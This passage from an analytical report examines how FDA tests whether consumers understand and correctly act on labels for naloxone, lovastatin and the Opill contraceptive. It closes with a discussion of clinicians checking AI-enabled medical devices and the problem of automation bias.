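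As with infusion pumps, such reports cannot show how often people make mistakes. Emergent had received 126 reports of medication errors for about 44 million sprays distributed in the United States and Canada, but many sprays expire unused. Surveys offer some evidence of success. In one by Abdelal and colleagues (2022), sponsored by a naloxone manufacturer, 125 people described an overdose in which they had used the prescription spray, and 95 per cent said the person had revived. Thirty per cent had needed three or more doses, although a carton contains only two. All the respondents had managed to give the drug, so the survey does not cover people who could not work out how to use the spray.

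### Testing by the regulator, and rehearsing an emergency

Because FDA wrote and tested the label itself, several companies could rely on one large study instead of each paying for its own. FDA also published results that a company might have preferred to keep quiet, including the missed targets, the coding errors and the lower scores from counting only fully correct answers. Outsiders can therefore check its reasoning, which is rarely possible with a manufacturer's validation test.

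But a regulator that writes a test also has an interest in the result. FDA wanted naloxone in shops, and it drafted the label, set the targets and then accepted a near miss. Outside contractors and a separate review team reduced this conflict of interest, but the reviewers still worked for the agency. Publishing the targets and results was probably the better safeguard.

Giving companies tested label text can also weaken their incentive to improve it. FDA asked companies to find a clearer way of telling people to call 911, but Emergent copied the existing text, which saved it a study. And a shared test covers only what products have in common. The fault in the carton arose when a company combined FDA's tested wording with its own untested packaging, so someone still had to test the finished product.

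The other feature that matters beyond drugs is the rehearsal of an emergency that most users will rarely or never face. They cannot learn from experience, and practising with the real product may use it up. Three of the error reports that FDA examined apparently involved people trying to teach themselves to use the spray, and one of them wasted a dose. An engineer who may one day have to halt an AI system quickly could have a similar problem if the only way to practise is to stop work that should continue.

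A rehearsal is informative only if it includes what makes the emergency hard. FDA recommends that at least some participants face the simulated overdose without having seen the package before, and that nobody remind them to read the directions. Timing each step, as PEGUS did for the first dose, would also help, as would deciding beforehand whether participants must actually wait three minutes or may just say they would. Even then, participants know that an emergency is coming, while a real rescuer may have bought the spray two years earlier and have to find it first.

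## Statins, where understanding the label did not produce correct choices

A rescuer who gives naloxone by mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the label can keep the decision simple. Deciding whether to take a statin is harder. Statins reduce the risk of a heart attack by lowering LDL cholesterol, which can clog arteries. High cholesterol normally causes no symptoms, so shoppers have to work out from blood tests, age and medical history whether they need the drug. Between 2000 and 2007, Merck tried three times to win approval to sell its statin lovastatin (brand name Mevacor) without a prescription in the United States. In its later studies, most people understood the main statements on the label, but most of those who decided to take the drug were unsuitable for it.

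### Three applications

FDA's outside advisers considered the drug each time. The table draws on two reports in The Hospitalist, *FDA Panels Vote Against Lovastatin's OTC Switch* and *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*.

| Meeting | Merck's proposal | Advisers' vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 mg a day | Against |
| January 2005 | 20 mg a day for men aged 45 or over and women aged 55 or over, with LDL of 130 to 170 mg/dL and two other risk factors for heart disease | 20–3 against |
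| December 2007 | 20 mg a day for the same ages and LDL range, with one other risk factor | 10–2 against, one abstention |

The first application failed because of concerns about safety and effectiveness, but the label also had problems. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the switch, cited FDA's finding that only 66 per cent of participants with low literacy, and 82 per cent of the others, knew not to combine lovastatin with erythromycin, an antibiotic that slows the body's breakdown of the statin.

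By 2005 the advisers agreed that 20 mg of the drug lowered cholesterol, and nearly all of them thought its risks to muscles and liver acceptable. According to *FDA panels vote against OTC status for statin drug* (Landers, 2005), their chairman, Alastair Wood, said that nonprescription drugs usually treat symptoms that people can identify, such as those of an allergy, whereas a statin treats a statistical risk. FDA declared the application "not approvable" and, according to FDAnews' *FDA Reviewers Indicate Mevacor OTC-Switch Application Not Convincing* (2007), told Merck to develop a label that more people would understand. Merck did so, but the new label did not persuade the advisers or FDA in 2007.

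### What people understood and what they chose

Catlin and Brass report that in Merck's label comprehension research, more than 90 per cent of participants understood what lovastatin treats, how much to take and how often. About 90 per cent understood the warnings about age, pregnancy, breastfeeding and liver disease, and knew to stop taking the drug if they developed muscle pain. Many nonprescription labels would pass with scores like these.

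Participants did much worse when the question was about themselves. Of the 209 who said they could start taking lovastatin "right away", only three, or 1 per cent, met all the criteria on the label. Catlin and Brass attribute this result to a study of actual use, but an FDA summary quoted in Sidney Wolfe's *Testimony on Public Health Dangers of Prescription-to-OTC Switch of Lovastatin (Mevacor)* places it in the label comprehension study, as does Pink Sheet's *FDA Says Mevacor OTC Label Needs “Major Revisions”*. Wolfe, a doctor at Public Citizen, testified against the switch, so his selection of findings is one-sided, though he quotes FDA's reviews with page numbers. The standard behind the 1 per cent figure was also harsh, because a person who missed one minor criterion counted as wrong.

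Merck's actual use study, CUSTOM, came closer to ordinary shopping by setting up mock pharmacies in 14 shopping malls, where 3,316 people looked at the product and could decide to buy and use it. Healio's *Panel rejected over-the-counter indication for statin* (2005) says Merck reported that 90 per cent behaved correctly according to its safety criteria and 55 per cent complied with everything on the label. FDA's reviewer concluded that more than 80 per cent had not selected appropriately. Only 484 users chose correctly at first, and only 68 of them without a doctor's input. Merck's 90 per cent figure covered safety alone, so it could include people who had nothing to gain from the drug.

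FDA found that a third of users did not know their LDL level at the first visit, and nearly 43 per cent had fewer than the two required risk factors. More than half had at least one condition for which the label advised caution or checking with a doctor. Nearly 38 per cent of the women were under 55, which worried the advisers because pregnant women should not take lovastatin. After starting treatment, 63 per cent of users had the follow-up cholesterol test that the label advised.

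### One study, two success rates

For the third application, Merck redesigned the label, added a decision tree and ran a self-selection study called SELECT. More than 1,400 people visited a simulated shop where a pharmacist was available, and decided whether lovastatin was right for them and whether they would buy it. One version of the label used LDL cholesterol and the other total cholesterol.

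Merck emphasised that about 72 per cent of participants judged correctly whether the drug was appropriate for them. Wolfe's *Testimony on the Public Health Dangers of Making Lovastatin (Mevacor) Available Over-the-Counter* cites an FDA reviewer's finding that 75 per cent of people who decided on their own to buy the drug were unsuitable for it. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of participants and the second is a share of those who decided to buy.

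FDA's later guidance on self-selection studies, published in 2013, sorts participants into four groups according to whether they should take the drug and whether they choose it. The table sorts the 662 people who saw the LDL label the same way. The Hospitalist gives the two counts of correct decisions. The counts of wrong decisions are estimates that assume the 75 per cent figure applied to this group. They are rough because judging a drug suitable is not quite the same as deciding to buy it.

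| | Suitable for the drug | Not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the drug | 34 (correct) | About 102 (wrong) |
| Refused the drug | About 87 (wrong) | 439 (correct) |

Under FDA's guidance, a sponsor could choose any of three success rates as its main result, provided that it fixes the choice in advance:

- **Everyone:** 473 of 662 people decided correctly, or 71 per cent.
- **People who chose the drug:** 34 of about 136 were right, or 25 per cent.
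- **People who should not take it:** 439 of about 541 refused it, or 81 per cent.

The overall rate looks respectable mainly because most participants were unsuitable and said no. If all 662 had refused without reading the label, about 82 per cent would have been right. Whenever more than half of the people who say yes are wrong, a group would score better if everybody said no. The rate among people who chose the drug is therefore more informative here, although it ignores suitable people who wrongly refused. By the same estimate, only about 28 per cent of suitable people, the group Merck wanted to treat, chose the drug.

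Participants in SELECT made several kinds of wrong choice. About a fifth of those who decided to buy lovastatin had a ten-year risk of heart disease below 5 per cent, a level at which there was no evidence that the drug would help them. About 30 per cent of participants with heart disease, diabetes or a previous stroke wanted to buy it, though they were too ill to treat themselves. Half of those in this group who already took a cholesterol-lowering drug said they would switch to lovastatin, which for most would have meant weaker treatment. Almost a third of would-be buyers already on such a drug said they would take both, which can raise the risk of muscle damage. Of the women who thought they qualified, 29 per cent were under 55.

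The score also depended on how researchers treated people who planned to ask for help. KFF Health News' *FDA Panel Considers Allowing Over-the-Counter Sales of Low-Dose Cholesterol Medication* reported the FDA's finding that 20 per cent answered all the eligibility questions correctly. NBC News' *Wrong people may take over-the-counter statin* reported that the share rose to 50 per cent if researchers counted people who said they would check some points with a doctor before buying. Asking a doctor is sensible when a buyer is unsure, but drugs are sold without a prescription so that most buyers will not need to.

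### Why comprehension was not enough

Comprehension questions give participants the facts they need. In FDA's example, the interviewer says that Sally is pregnant, and the participant only has to find the relevant warning. A shopper deciding whether to buy lovastatin has to supply every fact and then combine them.

Applying several criteria together is hard even when each one is easy to apply. As in the omeprazole example, people who apply each of six criteria correctly 95 per cent of the time get all six right only about 74 per cent of the time. With ten criteria, the figure falls to 60 per cent. A comprehension study that scored each criterion separately would still show 95 per cent for each one.

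The figure falls further when people don't know the facts they need about themselves. Suppose one of the six criteria is the LDL level, a third of people do not know theirs, as in CUSTOM, and those people guess correctly half the time. The success rate on that criterion drops from 95 to about 80 per cent, and the chance of getting all six right drops to 62 per cent. Clearer wording on the label would not help these people, because they need a blood test to learn their LDL level.

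The result is worse still because few people were suitable buyers, so even a modest error rate could make most buyers unsuitable. Healio reported that only 337 of the 3,316 people in CUSTOM, about one in ten, met the criteria. If 1,000 such people each had a 74 per cent chance of deciding correctly, 74 of the 100 suitable people would choose the drug, but so would 234 of the 900 unsuitable ones. About three-quarters of the buyers would then be unsuitable. This simple model overstates the problem somewhat, since a person who fails two criteria would have to misjudge both before buying.

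Some people who chose wrongly may have understood the warning but decided that it did not apply to them. A Merck representative told the 2005 meeting that potential buyers saw prescription drugs as being for sick people and nonprescription drugs as being for healthy people like themselves. Someone with heart disease might prefer to see themselves as healthy and so dismiss the warning. The selection figures do not distinguish these people from those who misread the label, so interviewers also have to ask people for their reasons.

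The label's criteria could also be wrong for a particular person. Eggers and Fischhoff (2007), in *A Behavioral Decision Research Approach Applied to FDA Decision Making*, used the evidence available in 2005 to model the best choice for hypothetical consumers. Some who followed the label exactly would have taken a drug they did not need or refused one that could help them. These errors were most likely for people with several risk factors, particularly female smokers under 55. A fixed age limit is easy to understand, but it excludes a woman of 50 whose smoking and blood pressure put her at higher risk than many women of 60. Exceptions for women like her would make the label more accurate but harder to apply.

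### How much the wrong choices mattered

Wood, who voted for the switch in 2005, called the objection about self-selection "paternalistic". He did not think FDA should refuse a drug because some buyers might not benefit, when most people at risk were getting no treatment. Thomas Pickering, one of the two members who voted in favour in 2007, made a similar argument about unmet need. The argument is serious because counting unsuitable buyers shows how often people departed from the label, but not how many heart attacks the drug would have prevented or injuries it would have caused.

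Frank Davidoff, who voted against in 2005, thought the benefit would largely disappear. He cited an estimate that about 35 suitable people would have to take a statin for six years to prevent one cardiovascular event. If three-quarters of buyers were unsuitable and gained nothing, the number would rise to 140. That is probably too pessimistic, since a statin would also help some unsuitable buyers at high risk. But those buyers were the most likely to give up stronger treatment or go without a doctor's care, and a count of benefits would miss that harm.

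The evidence Merck presented favored Davidoff's side. The company was asking FDA to remove the doctor from the decision, but its own study showed that most people who chose correctly had relied on one. Many of the advisers who voted no in 2005 would have accepted an arrangement like Britain's, where pharmacists could sell a low dose of another statin, simvastatin, after asking customers about their health. American law had no category for such sales, and Landers notes that only Congress could create one.

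### Software that makes the check

Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* reports that five American attempts to sell a statin without a prescription had failed by 2021. A team led by Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the clinic, then tried a web application, which can ask the same questions as a pharmacist. AstraZeneca, which sells the statin rosuvastatin as Crestor, sponsored the work.

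Citeline's *In AstraZeneca-Sponsored Study, Digital App Corrects OTC Statin Self-Selection Problem* describes an app in which users enter personal details, including recent cholesterol and blood pressure readings. The app applies the criteria and tells them that the drug is OK to use, that they should ask a doctor, or that the drug is not right for them. Users no longer have to remember or combine the cut-offs.

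The team first compared the application's answers with clinicians' judgements for 500 people, without telling participants what the application had decided. Healio's *Web app for self-prescription of statins 96% concordant with physician reviewers* (2021) reports agreement in 96.2 per cent of cases. As in SELECT, the overall figure is misleadingly high, because both the application and the clinicians rejected 91.6 per cent of participants. A program that rejected everyone would have agreed with the clinicians at least that often. The application approved about 26 people, and clinicians agreed on 23 of them, or 88 per cent. That is far better than the 25 per cent in SELECT, but with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 70 to 98 per cent. The application also wrongly rejected 14 people, so its errors were more often rejections than approvals.

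The larger TACTiC trial, published in 2024, extended the testing to actual use. The American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024) reports that it had 1,196 participants, with a median age of 63 and a median ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10.1 per cent. They used the application to find out whether they qualified for 5 mg of rosuvastatin a day, and clinicians assessed them separately. Treatment lasted six months and ended with another clinician interview by video or phone.

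Cleveland Clinic (2024) reports that the initial selection was correct for 90.7 per cent of participants. Among those who entered the treatment period, 98.1 per cent used the drug appropriately. LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 35.5 per cent, which is good evidence that people took the tablets, since a blood test does not depend on their memory or honesty. Adverse events led 7.1 per cent to stop.

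These results are much more encouraging than Merck's, although the two programmes recruited different people and scored them differently. Nissen had said in 2021 that FDA wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy. The measured rate reached that level, but its lower confidence limit is about 89 per cent, so it would narrowly miss a 90 per cent target under FDA's rule for label studies. Only 4.1 per cent of participants, about 49 people, had limited literacy, whereas FDA usually wants a third in a label study. An application that asks one question at a time might suit weak readers better than a printed panel, but 49 people are too few to establish that.

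### The additional-condition rule

In December 2024 FDA published a rule that allows a company to sell a drug without a prescription on an additional condition when a label alone is not enough to ensure correct selection or use. For example, the buyer may first have to complete a questionnaire in an app, which then becomes part of what FDA has to approve. For statins, this comes close to the pharmacist's check that the 2005 advisers wanted, but it doesn't require a new category of drug.

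To use the new route, a company must first show that an ordinary label fails, as Citeline's *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take ‘Fail-First’ Step* explains. This requirement stops companies from adding software to products that don't need it, which would shut out buyers who have no smartphone or don't want to give an app their medical history. Citeline suggested that rosuvastatin could be the first drug to use the route. Merck spent years producing this kind of evidence for another statin, lovastatin. Richardson, of PEGUS Research, said lovastatin's requirements could not fit into the "simple boxes" of the standard label, according to Citeline's *With Limits Of OTC Drug Fact Label ‘Simple Boxes,' Complicated Conditions Remain*.

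### What the user no longer has to understand

The application improves the decision by taking over the part that people do badly. A suitable user may get the right answer without knowing why. That may be a good tradeoff for a statin, since the aim is to treat the right people, and patients who get a prescription often don't know the criteria either.

A drawback of relying on the application is that users become less able to notice its errors. People who misread a label make different mistakes, independently of one another. But if a programmer enters the wrong cholesterol limit, the application gives the same bad advice to everyone near that limit, and people who never learned the criteria have no reason to question it. The developers therefore need to understand the rules and test every update.

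The application also depends on people entering accurate answers. A buyer who does not know her LDL level can guess, and one whom the application has rejected can go back and change an answer. Trial participants who expect a clinician to interview them have less reason to do either than ordinary customers. Comparing the application's decision with a clinician's may not reveal the error, because if both rely on the same false cholesterol reading, they will agree on the wrong answer. Laboratories could send results directly to the application, which would remove that error but make the product harder to buy.

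Users still need some understanding after the purchase. A man whom the application approved in January still has to recognise muscle pain in March as a reason to stop, or realise that a new prescription changes whether he should take the statin. TACTiC's high rate of appropriate use suggests that people can manage this for six months with the application's help, but statin treatment usually lasts for years.

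The trial tested people and software together, so a good result supports selling the drug with the software. It does not show what people would do if the software failed. Similarly, if an engineer relies on a monitoring tool to approve a training run, a test in which the tool always works would measure how well the two perform together, but not whether the engineer could catch a false approval. In a statin trial, researchers could test this by deliberately giving some participants a wrong answer, such as approval for someone already taking a statin, and counting how many object before they receive any drug.

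## Opill, approved despite disputed consumer studies

FDA turned down lovastatin after Merck's studies showed that most would-be buyers were unsuitable for it. In July 2023 the agency approved norgestrel (brand name Opill), the first daily contraceptive pill that Americans could buy without a prescription. It did so even though half of the main messages in the label study missed their comprehension targets, and nearly a third of the users in the actual use study reported taking more tablets than they had received.

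Opill's active ingredient, norgestrel, is a progestin, a synthetic hormone. FDA first approved it as a prescription pill in 1973, and its maker stopped selling it in 2005 for commercial reasons. Most contraceptive pills also contain oestrogen, which raises the risk of blood clots. Norgestrel does not raise that risk, but it wears off quickly, so a woman who takes it more than three hours late has to use condoms for the next two days. HRA Pharma, the company behind Opill, therefore had to show that women would take it on time, and that those who should not take it, especially women who have had breast cancer, would choose not to.

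### Seven missed messages

In 2021 the company tested the label on 477 women and girls aged 11 to 50, in interviews by video. By FDA's count, seven of the 14 primary messages missed their 90 per cent targets:

| Message | All participants (lower limit) | Limited literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Start the next pack without a break | 91.6% (88.8%) | 82.5% |
| Use condoms for the first two days | 87.2% (83.9%) | 81.0% |
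| Ask a doctor first about bleeding between periods | 86.0% (82.5%) | 82.5% |
| Use condoms for two days after vomiting or severe diarrhoea | 85.1% (81.6%) | 70.6% |
| Do not use if you have ever had breast cancer | 83.7% (80.0%) | 82.5% |
| After a late or missed tablet, return to the usual time | 83.2% (79.6%) | 73.8% |
| After a late or missed tablet, use condoms for two days | 83.2% (79.6%) | 70.6% |

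Participants understood the basic routine much better. Ninety-nine per cent knew to take a tablet every day, and 98 per cent knew to take it at the same time each day.

The scores on the questions about breast cancer and about using condoms after a missed tablet are almost identical, but the mistakes would have different consequences. Many people who got the breast cancer question wrong had confused the "do not use" warning for breast cancer with the "ask a doctor" warning for any cancer. They often said that the pill was not okay but cited the wrong line. A woman who made that mistake would at least talk to a doctor, though FDA worried that someone without easy access to one might take the pill in the meantime. Not knowing to use condoms after a missed tablet could lead to pregnancy.

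HRA Pharma could have avoided some of the confusion by following FDA's advice to change "any cancer" to "other types of cancer". FDA had also told the company to make the warning that Opill is not a morning-after pill a primary message. The company made it a secondary message, which had no comprehension target. Only 76 per cent of participants understood it, and 57 per cent of those with limited literacy. A separate study of the leaflet inside the pack had no primary messages, and therefore no targets.

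### Women who should not take the pill

The company also recruited 206 women with current or past breast cancer and asked whether Opill was okay for them to use. By FDA's count, 195 (95 per cent) correctly said no. The lower confidence limit was 91 per cent, which met the 90 per cent target.

In the reverse of the lovastatin result, women with breast cancer chose well, although many women without it had misread the warning. A likely reason is that women who have had breast cancer already know from their doctors to be careful with hormones.

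The result is somewhat uncertain. Four of the women gave the right answer for a reason unrelated to breast cancer, and when FDA counted their answers as wrong, the lower limit fell to 88 per cent. Only ten of the 206 women had limited literacy. One woman who chose wrongly thought the warning meant that the product was "for people who ever had breast cancer".

The actual use study, called ACCESS, began by asking 1,772 people interested in an oral contraceptive the same question, whether the pill was okay for them to use. FDA judged that 92 of them should have said no or asked a doctor first, and that only 25 (27 per cent) did. The company reported 66 out of 78 (85 per cent). The two disagreed about some medical histories and about women who said the pill was okay for them but then declined to buy it. The company counted these women as having correctly refused, but FDA did not, because people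 decline to buy things for many reasons, including the price.

FDA was right about the scoring, but the 27 per cent figure probably makes the women look more careless than they were. The label told many of them to ask a doctor, but the study gave them no way to leave, do so and come back. Of 25 women with unexplained bleeding that they had not discussed with a doctor, 17 said the pill was okay for them. Some may have meant to ask a doctor before taking it, and the study did not reliably record whether they did.

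As with lovastatin, the overall rate of correct decisions is of little use. It was 85 per cent by FDA's count, but would have been about 95 per cent if everyone had said yes.

### More tablets than the study had supplied

In the second part of ACCESS, 955 people bought Opill at $10 for a 28-day pack or $20 for three, and 883 recorded using it for up to 24 weeks. They reported each day's tablets in an electronic diary. FDA compared the diaries with the packs supplied and found that 261 people, or 30 per cent, had reported taking more tablets than they had received.

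The diary made it easy to misreport doses. Participants earned money for each day they completed, whether or not they had taken a tablet. They could fill in a day up to ten days late, and anyone who had fallen behind had to start with the earliest missing day and work forward. For each day, the diary could ask up to four times whether they had taken another tablet. It did not check the answers against the number of tablets a person had bought.

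Suppose a woman bought one pack of 28 tablets and reported taking one a day for 84 days. Her diary would show perfect adherence, although she could have taken the pill on at most a third of those days. FDA's check would catch this because she reported more tablets than she had bought, but it would miss a woman who bought 84 tablets, took 60 and reported 84. The 261 participants are therefore only those who reported more tablets than they had, and others may have exaggerated too. *Decisional Memorandum* (Murry, 2023), which sets out the reasons for approval, adds that 39 per cent of the remaining participants reported taking more than one tablet on at least one day. Karen Murry was then deputy director of FDA's nonprescription drug office.

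FDA recalculated the main results in two ways, first leaving out the 261 and then counting all their reports as wrong:

| Measure | Target for lower limit | Company's result | Without the 261 | Counting the 261 as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a tablet | 85% | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| Participants who took a tablet on at least 85% of days | 85% | 85% | 83% | 59% |
| Doses within three hours of the usual time | 80% | 96% | 95% | 64% |

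The second measure is the most informative because it shows how many people took the pill regularly. It missed its target even in the company's analysis, with a lower limit of 82 per cent. If the other 622 participants reported truthfully, the true share could be anywhere from 59 per cent, if none of the 261 took the pill regularly, to about 88 per cent, if all of them did. It could be below 59 per cent if some of the 622 also exaggerated.

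All these figures also leave out days with no diary entry. When the company counted those days as missed tablets, its result for the second measure fell from 85 to 72 per cent.

### The company's reply

According to HBW Insight's *‘Over-Reporting’ An ‘Inherent Risk’ In Self-Report Study*, HRA Pharma called over-reporting an inherent risk of self-report studies. The company conceded that the cause was "incompletely understood" but maintained that its results still held. The table partly supports this, since excluding the 261 hardly changes the results. But that comparison assumes that the remaining participants reported accurately, which is in dispute. HBW Insight's *Cloud Over FDA Advisory Panel Meeting From ‘Over-Reporting’* reported that a company consultant also argued that ACCESS met or exceeded the standards of most adherence studies. That may be true, but a study that never compares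 reports with supply would not detect over-reporting.

The company interviewed 76 of the 261 over-reporters, one to three years after they had enrolled. Almost half said they had over-reported by accident, and 23 said they had obtained extra pills, mostly from the study sites. The company suspected that people with the largest discrepancies had invented doses to keep earning diary payments without buying more packs, but FDA called this speculative. Its reviewers noted that 20 per cent of the over-reporters had limited literacy, against 11 per cent of the others, so some might have misunderstood the diary or even the directions for the pill. HBW Insight reported that the head of FDA's nonprescription drug office told the advisers the finding was "really quite extraordinary".

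### Why the advisers and FDA said yes

FDA's outside advisers met on 9 and 10 May 2023 and voted 17 to 0 that the benefits of nonprescription sale exceeded the risks. According to the FDA minutes, they relied mainly on broad clinical experience as well as the data. They thought women with breast cancer would almost always be under an oncologist's care, and that many women already see a doctor about abnormal bleeding. When FDA asked whether people with limited literacy would use the pill correctly, the members replied that this group had the highest risk of unintended pregnancy and so had the most to gain from easier access. Cynthia Baur, a health literacy specialist on the committee, said the data were not perfect but were adequate to show that many people could use the drug as intended (Advisory Board, 2023).

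NCHR (2023), a think tank that studies medical products, criticized the application, but it also thought FDA was worrying too much about daily adherence, since women with prescriptions don't always take their pills on time either. It was more concerned about young teenagers. In the label study, only 66 per cent of those aged 11 to 14 knew to use condoms after a missed tablet.

Murry wrote that the over-reporting was the hardest part of the decision, and that ACCESS had not produced reliable data on daily use. She based much of her case on pregnancies instead. The usual measure, the Pearl Index, is the number of pregnancies per 100 women in a year of use. The company calculated 2.2 for ACCESS, from six pregnancies, while FDA counted nine and got 3.4. Invented diary days lower the index because they add time on the pill but cannot add pregnancies during use. Without the over-reporters, the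 figure rose to 4.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 8.8).

Murry expected about 7 pregnancies a year per 100 women in ordinary use of Opill, or somewhat more. Her figures for condoms and spermicides, the contraceptives already available without a prescription, were 14 to 28. Opill would have to fail about twice as often as she expected before it was no better than the most effective of these. Over a third of ACCESS participants had been using no contraception when they joined, and about 85 per cent of sexually active women who use none become pregnant within a year.

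The pregnancy figures also have weaknesses. The researchers lost contact with a quarter of users, some of whom may have become pregnant, and did not ask those under 18 about their sexual activity. Some women may also switch to Opill from a more effective method, such as an intrauterine device. Murry acknowledged this risk but expected a net reduction in the about three million unintended pregnancies in the United States each year.

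The possible harms were small by comparison. A progestin might make some cancers grow or return, but these cancers are uncommon in women under 40, and most women who chose wrongly in the breast cancer study saw a doctor at least twice a year. Irregular bleeding, which 21 per cent of ACCESS participants had, could hide a serious disease, but cancer of the womb lining affects only 0.037 per cent of women under 50. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of blood clots than even pills that contain oestrogen.

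FDA also required two packaging changes. The blister pack, which a user sees whenever she takes a tablet, had to carry a reminder about condoms after a missed dose, and the front of the carton had to state that Opill is not an emergency contraceptive. Both are sensible responses to what participants got wrong. As with the naloxone carton, FDA did not require a test of the new design before approval.

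### When a missed target should still count

A missed target can reasonably matter more for one drug than for another. Opill would probably prevent pregnancies even if many women took it irregularly, so its approval could be justified across a wide range of ACCESS results. Lovastatin had no such margin, because its benefit depended on the right people buying it.

A missed target is also easier to accept if other evidence addresses that failure. The study of women with breast cancer did this for the cancer warning, because it tested the people a mistake could harm. There was no such evidence for daily use. Murry took some reassurance from the label study, in which over 90 per cent of participants understood that they should take the pill at the same time every day. But FDA itself says that comprehension does not predict behaviour.

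Flexibility goes too far if the drug would have won approval whatever the study found. According to the minutes, the advisers did not comment on the data's limitations for judging whether consumers would use the pill correctly. Murry wrote that the advisers had generally based their votes on clinical or scientific experience and the likely benefit to public health. That may have been good judgement about a drug with a long safety record. But if no plausible result would have changed a vote, the company and its participants spent two years on a study that could not affect the decision.

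Approving a drug after a flawed study also affects the next company's incentives. HRA Pharma had abandoned an earlier use study because its electronic diary failed, and FDA had told it to fix the problem before starting ACCESS. FDA had also asked for at least 30 per cent of participants to have limited literacy, but only 13 per cent of those in ACCESS did. A future sponsor could conclude that FDA will approve a popular drug even if its study is flawed. Murry answered that FDA will expect sponsors to show in a preliminary study that people can fill in the diary correctly. The advisers also suggested that participants' pay not depend on the number of entries they make.

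Summaries of the results can also leave out missed targets. Murry's memorandum names two messages "of note" that fell short, one of which was secondary and so had no target. A legal summary on JD Supra then stated that the label had met its thresholds for "all but two endpoints", although seven of the 14 primary messages had missed theirs. *A review of recommendations, efficacy, and patient safety for over-the-counter norgestrel* presents the 85 and 96 per cent adherence figures as evidence that women can use the pill without professional help, and its summary of ACCESS does not mention the over-reporting.

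One remedy would be for FDA to set both a target and a lower floor before a study begins. If a result fell between the two, FDA would weigh the consequences as it does now. If it fell below the floor, the company would have to revise the label and test it again before approval, whatever the drug's benefits. HRA Pharma's two messages about late or missed tablets had lower confidence limits of 79.6 per cent, so the company would have had to retest them under a floor of 80 per cent but not under one of 75 per cent. Choosing the floor takes the same judgement about harm and benefit, but FDA would have to make it before anyone knew which floors the results would meet.

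## AI-enabled medical devices and the clinicians who check them

Every tablet in a pack of Opill is the same, so users can follow fixed directions. But a radiologist who reads scans with AI has to decide for each scan whether to accept the software's result. If the software is right about 95 scans in 100, the display may look no different for the five it gets wrong.

FDA regulates software that analyses medical images as a device, so the validation test already applies to it. The agency has also begun to ask whether users understand the software's output. It has given much less attention to whether they notice when the output is wrong, and experiments suggest that users often miss these errors.

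### What the draft guidance asks for

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) sets out what a manufacturer should submit when it applies to sell a device that uses AI. It was still a draft in October 2026. FDA had ranked it as a second-tier priority on its guidance list for fiscal year 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finalising it was now among the agency's top priorities.

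Manufacturers should show that the device performs to specification and also "demonstrate users' ability to interact with and understand the device as intended". The draft gives several reasons this is difficult with AI. A model may rely on correlations with no obvious biological meaning. Its accuracy may differ between subtypes of a disease without users knowing, or decline when a hospital changes its equipment. With a deep neural network, even full information about the inputs and internal weights may not explain a recommendation, so users may be unable to check it independently. The problem is worse if they have little training in interpreting models, must act urgently or use a model that keeps changing.

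The draft's remedy is largely labelling. The label should explain what the output means, how much of the work the device automates, what data the manufacturer used to develop and test the model, and how accurate the model is, both overall and for important groups of patients. It should also list known limitations. For example, when the model suggests a rare form of a disease, a doctor may want to know that the training data included only a few patients with it. Even a simple term like "sex" can need defining, because a hospital may record sex at birth while the manufacturer's data used self-reported sex.

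A label this detailed is easy to misunderstand, so in the draft the FDA asks manufacturers to treat missing or unclear information as a hazard and to consider knowledge tasks at every stage from installation to interpreting the results. The FDA counts as users both the clinicians who read a device's output and the administrators who decide how to deploy it.

If the device has a critical task, the manufacturer should run the ordinary validation test. If it has none, the manufacturer may not need to submit a validation report, but it can use a smaller usability evaluation to show, for example, that an on-screen warning works. That evaluation, much like the European leaflet test, should show that users can find the information and apply it. The draft sets no sample size or pass mark. One suggestion is a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the AI's outputs and what they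 did next.

The draft is stricter about accuracy. It says manufacturers should set their performance goals in advance and compare them with the limits of a 95 per cent confidence interval, as sponsors do in a drug label study. For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the main evidence is usually a *reader study*, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device.

### Software whose basis a clinician can review

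Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from device regulation in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, a program must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information and support a health professional's decision rather than replace it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

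FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. For the last condition, it recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, with enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own. It also recommends that the program flag missing or unexpected patient information. FDA does not think programs for urgent decisions can meet the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from standard measurements may therefore avoid device regulation, while one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours would not.

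The guidance discusses *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or miss something the system did not mention. FDA notes that time pressure makes both errors more likely. According to National Law Review, the 2026 version largely stops treating urgency as automatically disqualifying under the condition about replacing judgement. FDA now considers urgency, along with the level of automation, when assessing whether a clinician can review the basis for a suggestion.

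But the exemption depends on what the software lets a clinician do, and a doctor may never open a clear explanation that is one click away. FDA says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, so the exemption often rests on assumed rather than demonstrated understanding. FDA also does not intend to enforce device requirements on an otherwise exempt program that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. This is practical, but a single recommendation gives the doctor less reason to consider alternatives than a list would.

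A developer could test the condition cheaply by giving doctors some recommendations that conflict with the patient information displayed alongside, and counting how many doctors object.

### Operating the software and catching its mistakes

Suppose a company makes a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms and gives each mark a score from 0 to 100. The program remains a device because it analyses images. Its users are the radiologists who read the mammograms and the administrators who set the lowest score at which a mark appears.

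In a validation test of this invented product, 15 radiologists open cases, show and hide the marks, and record their decisions. They then explain what a score of 35 means and for which patients the program is less accurate. Fifteen administrators change the threshold and check which setting is active, and neither group makes a mistake.

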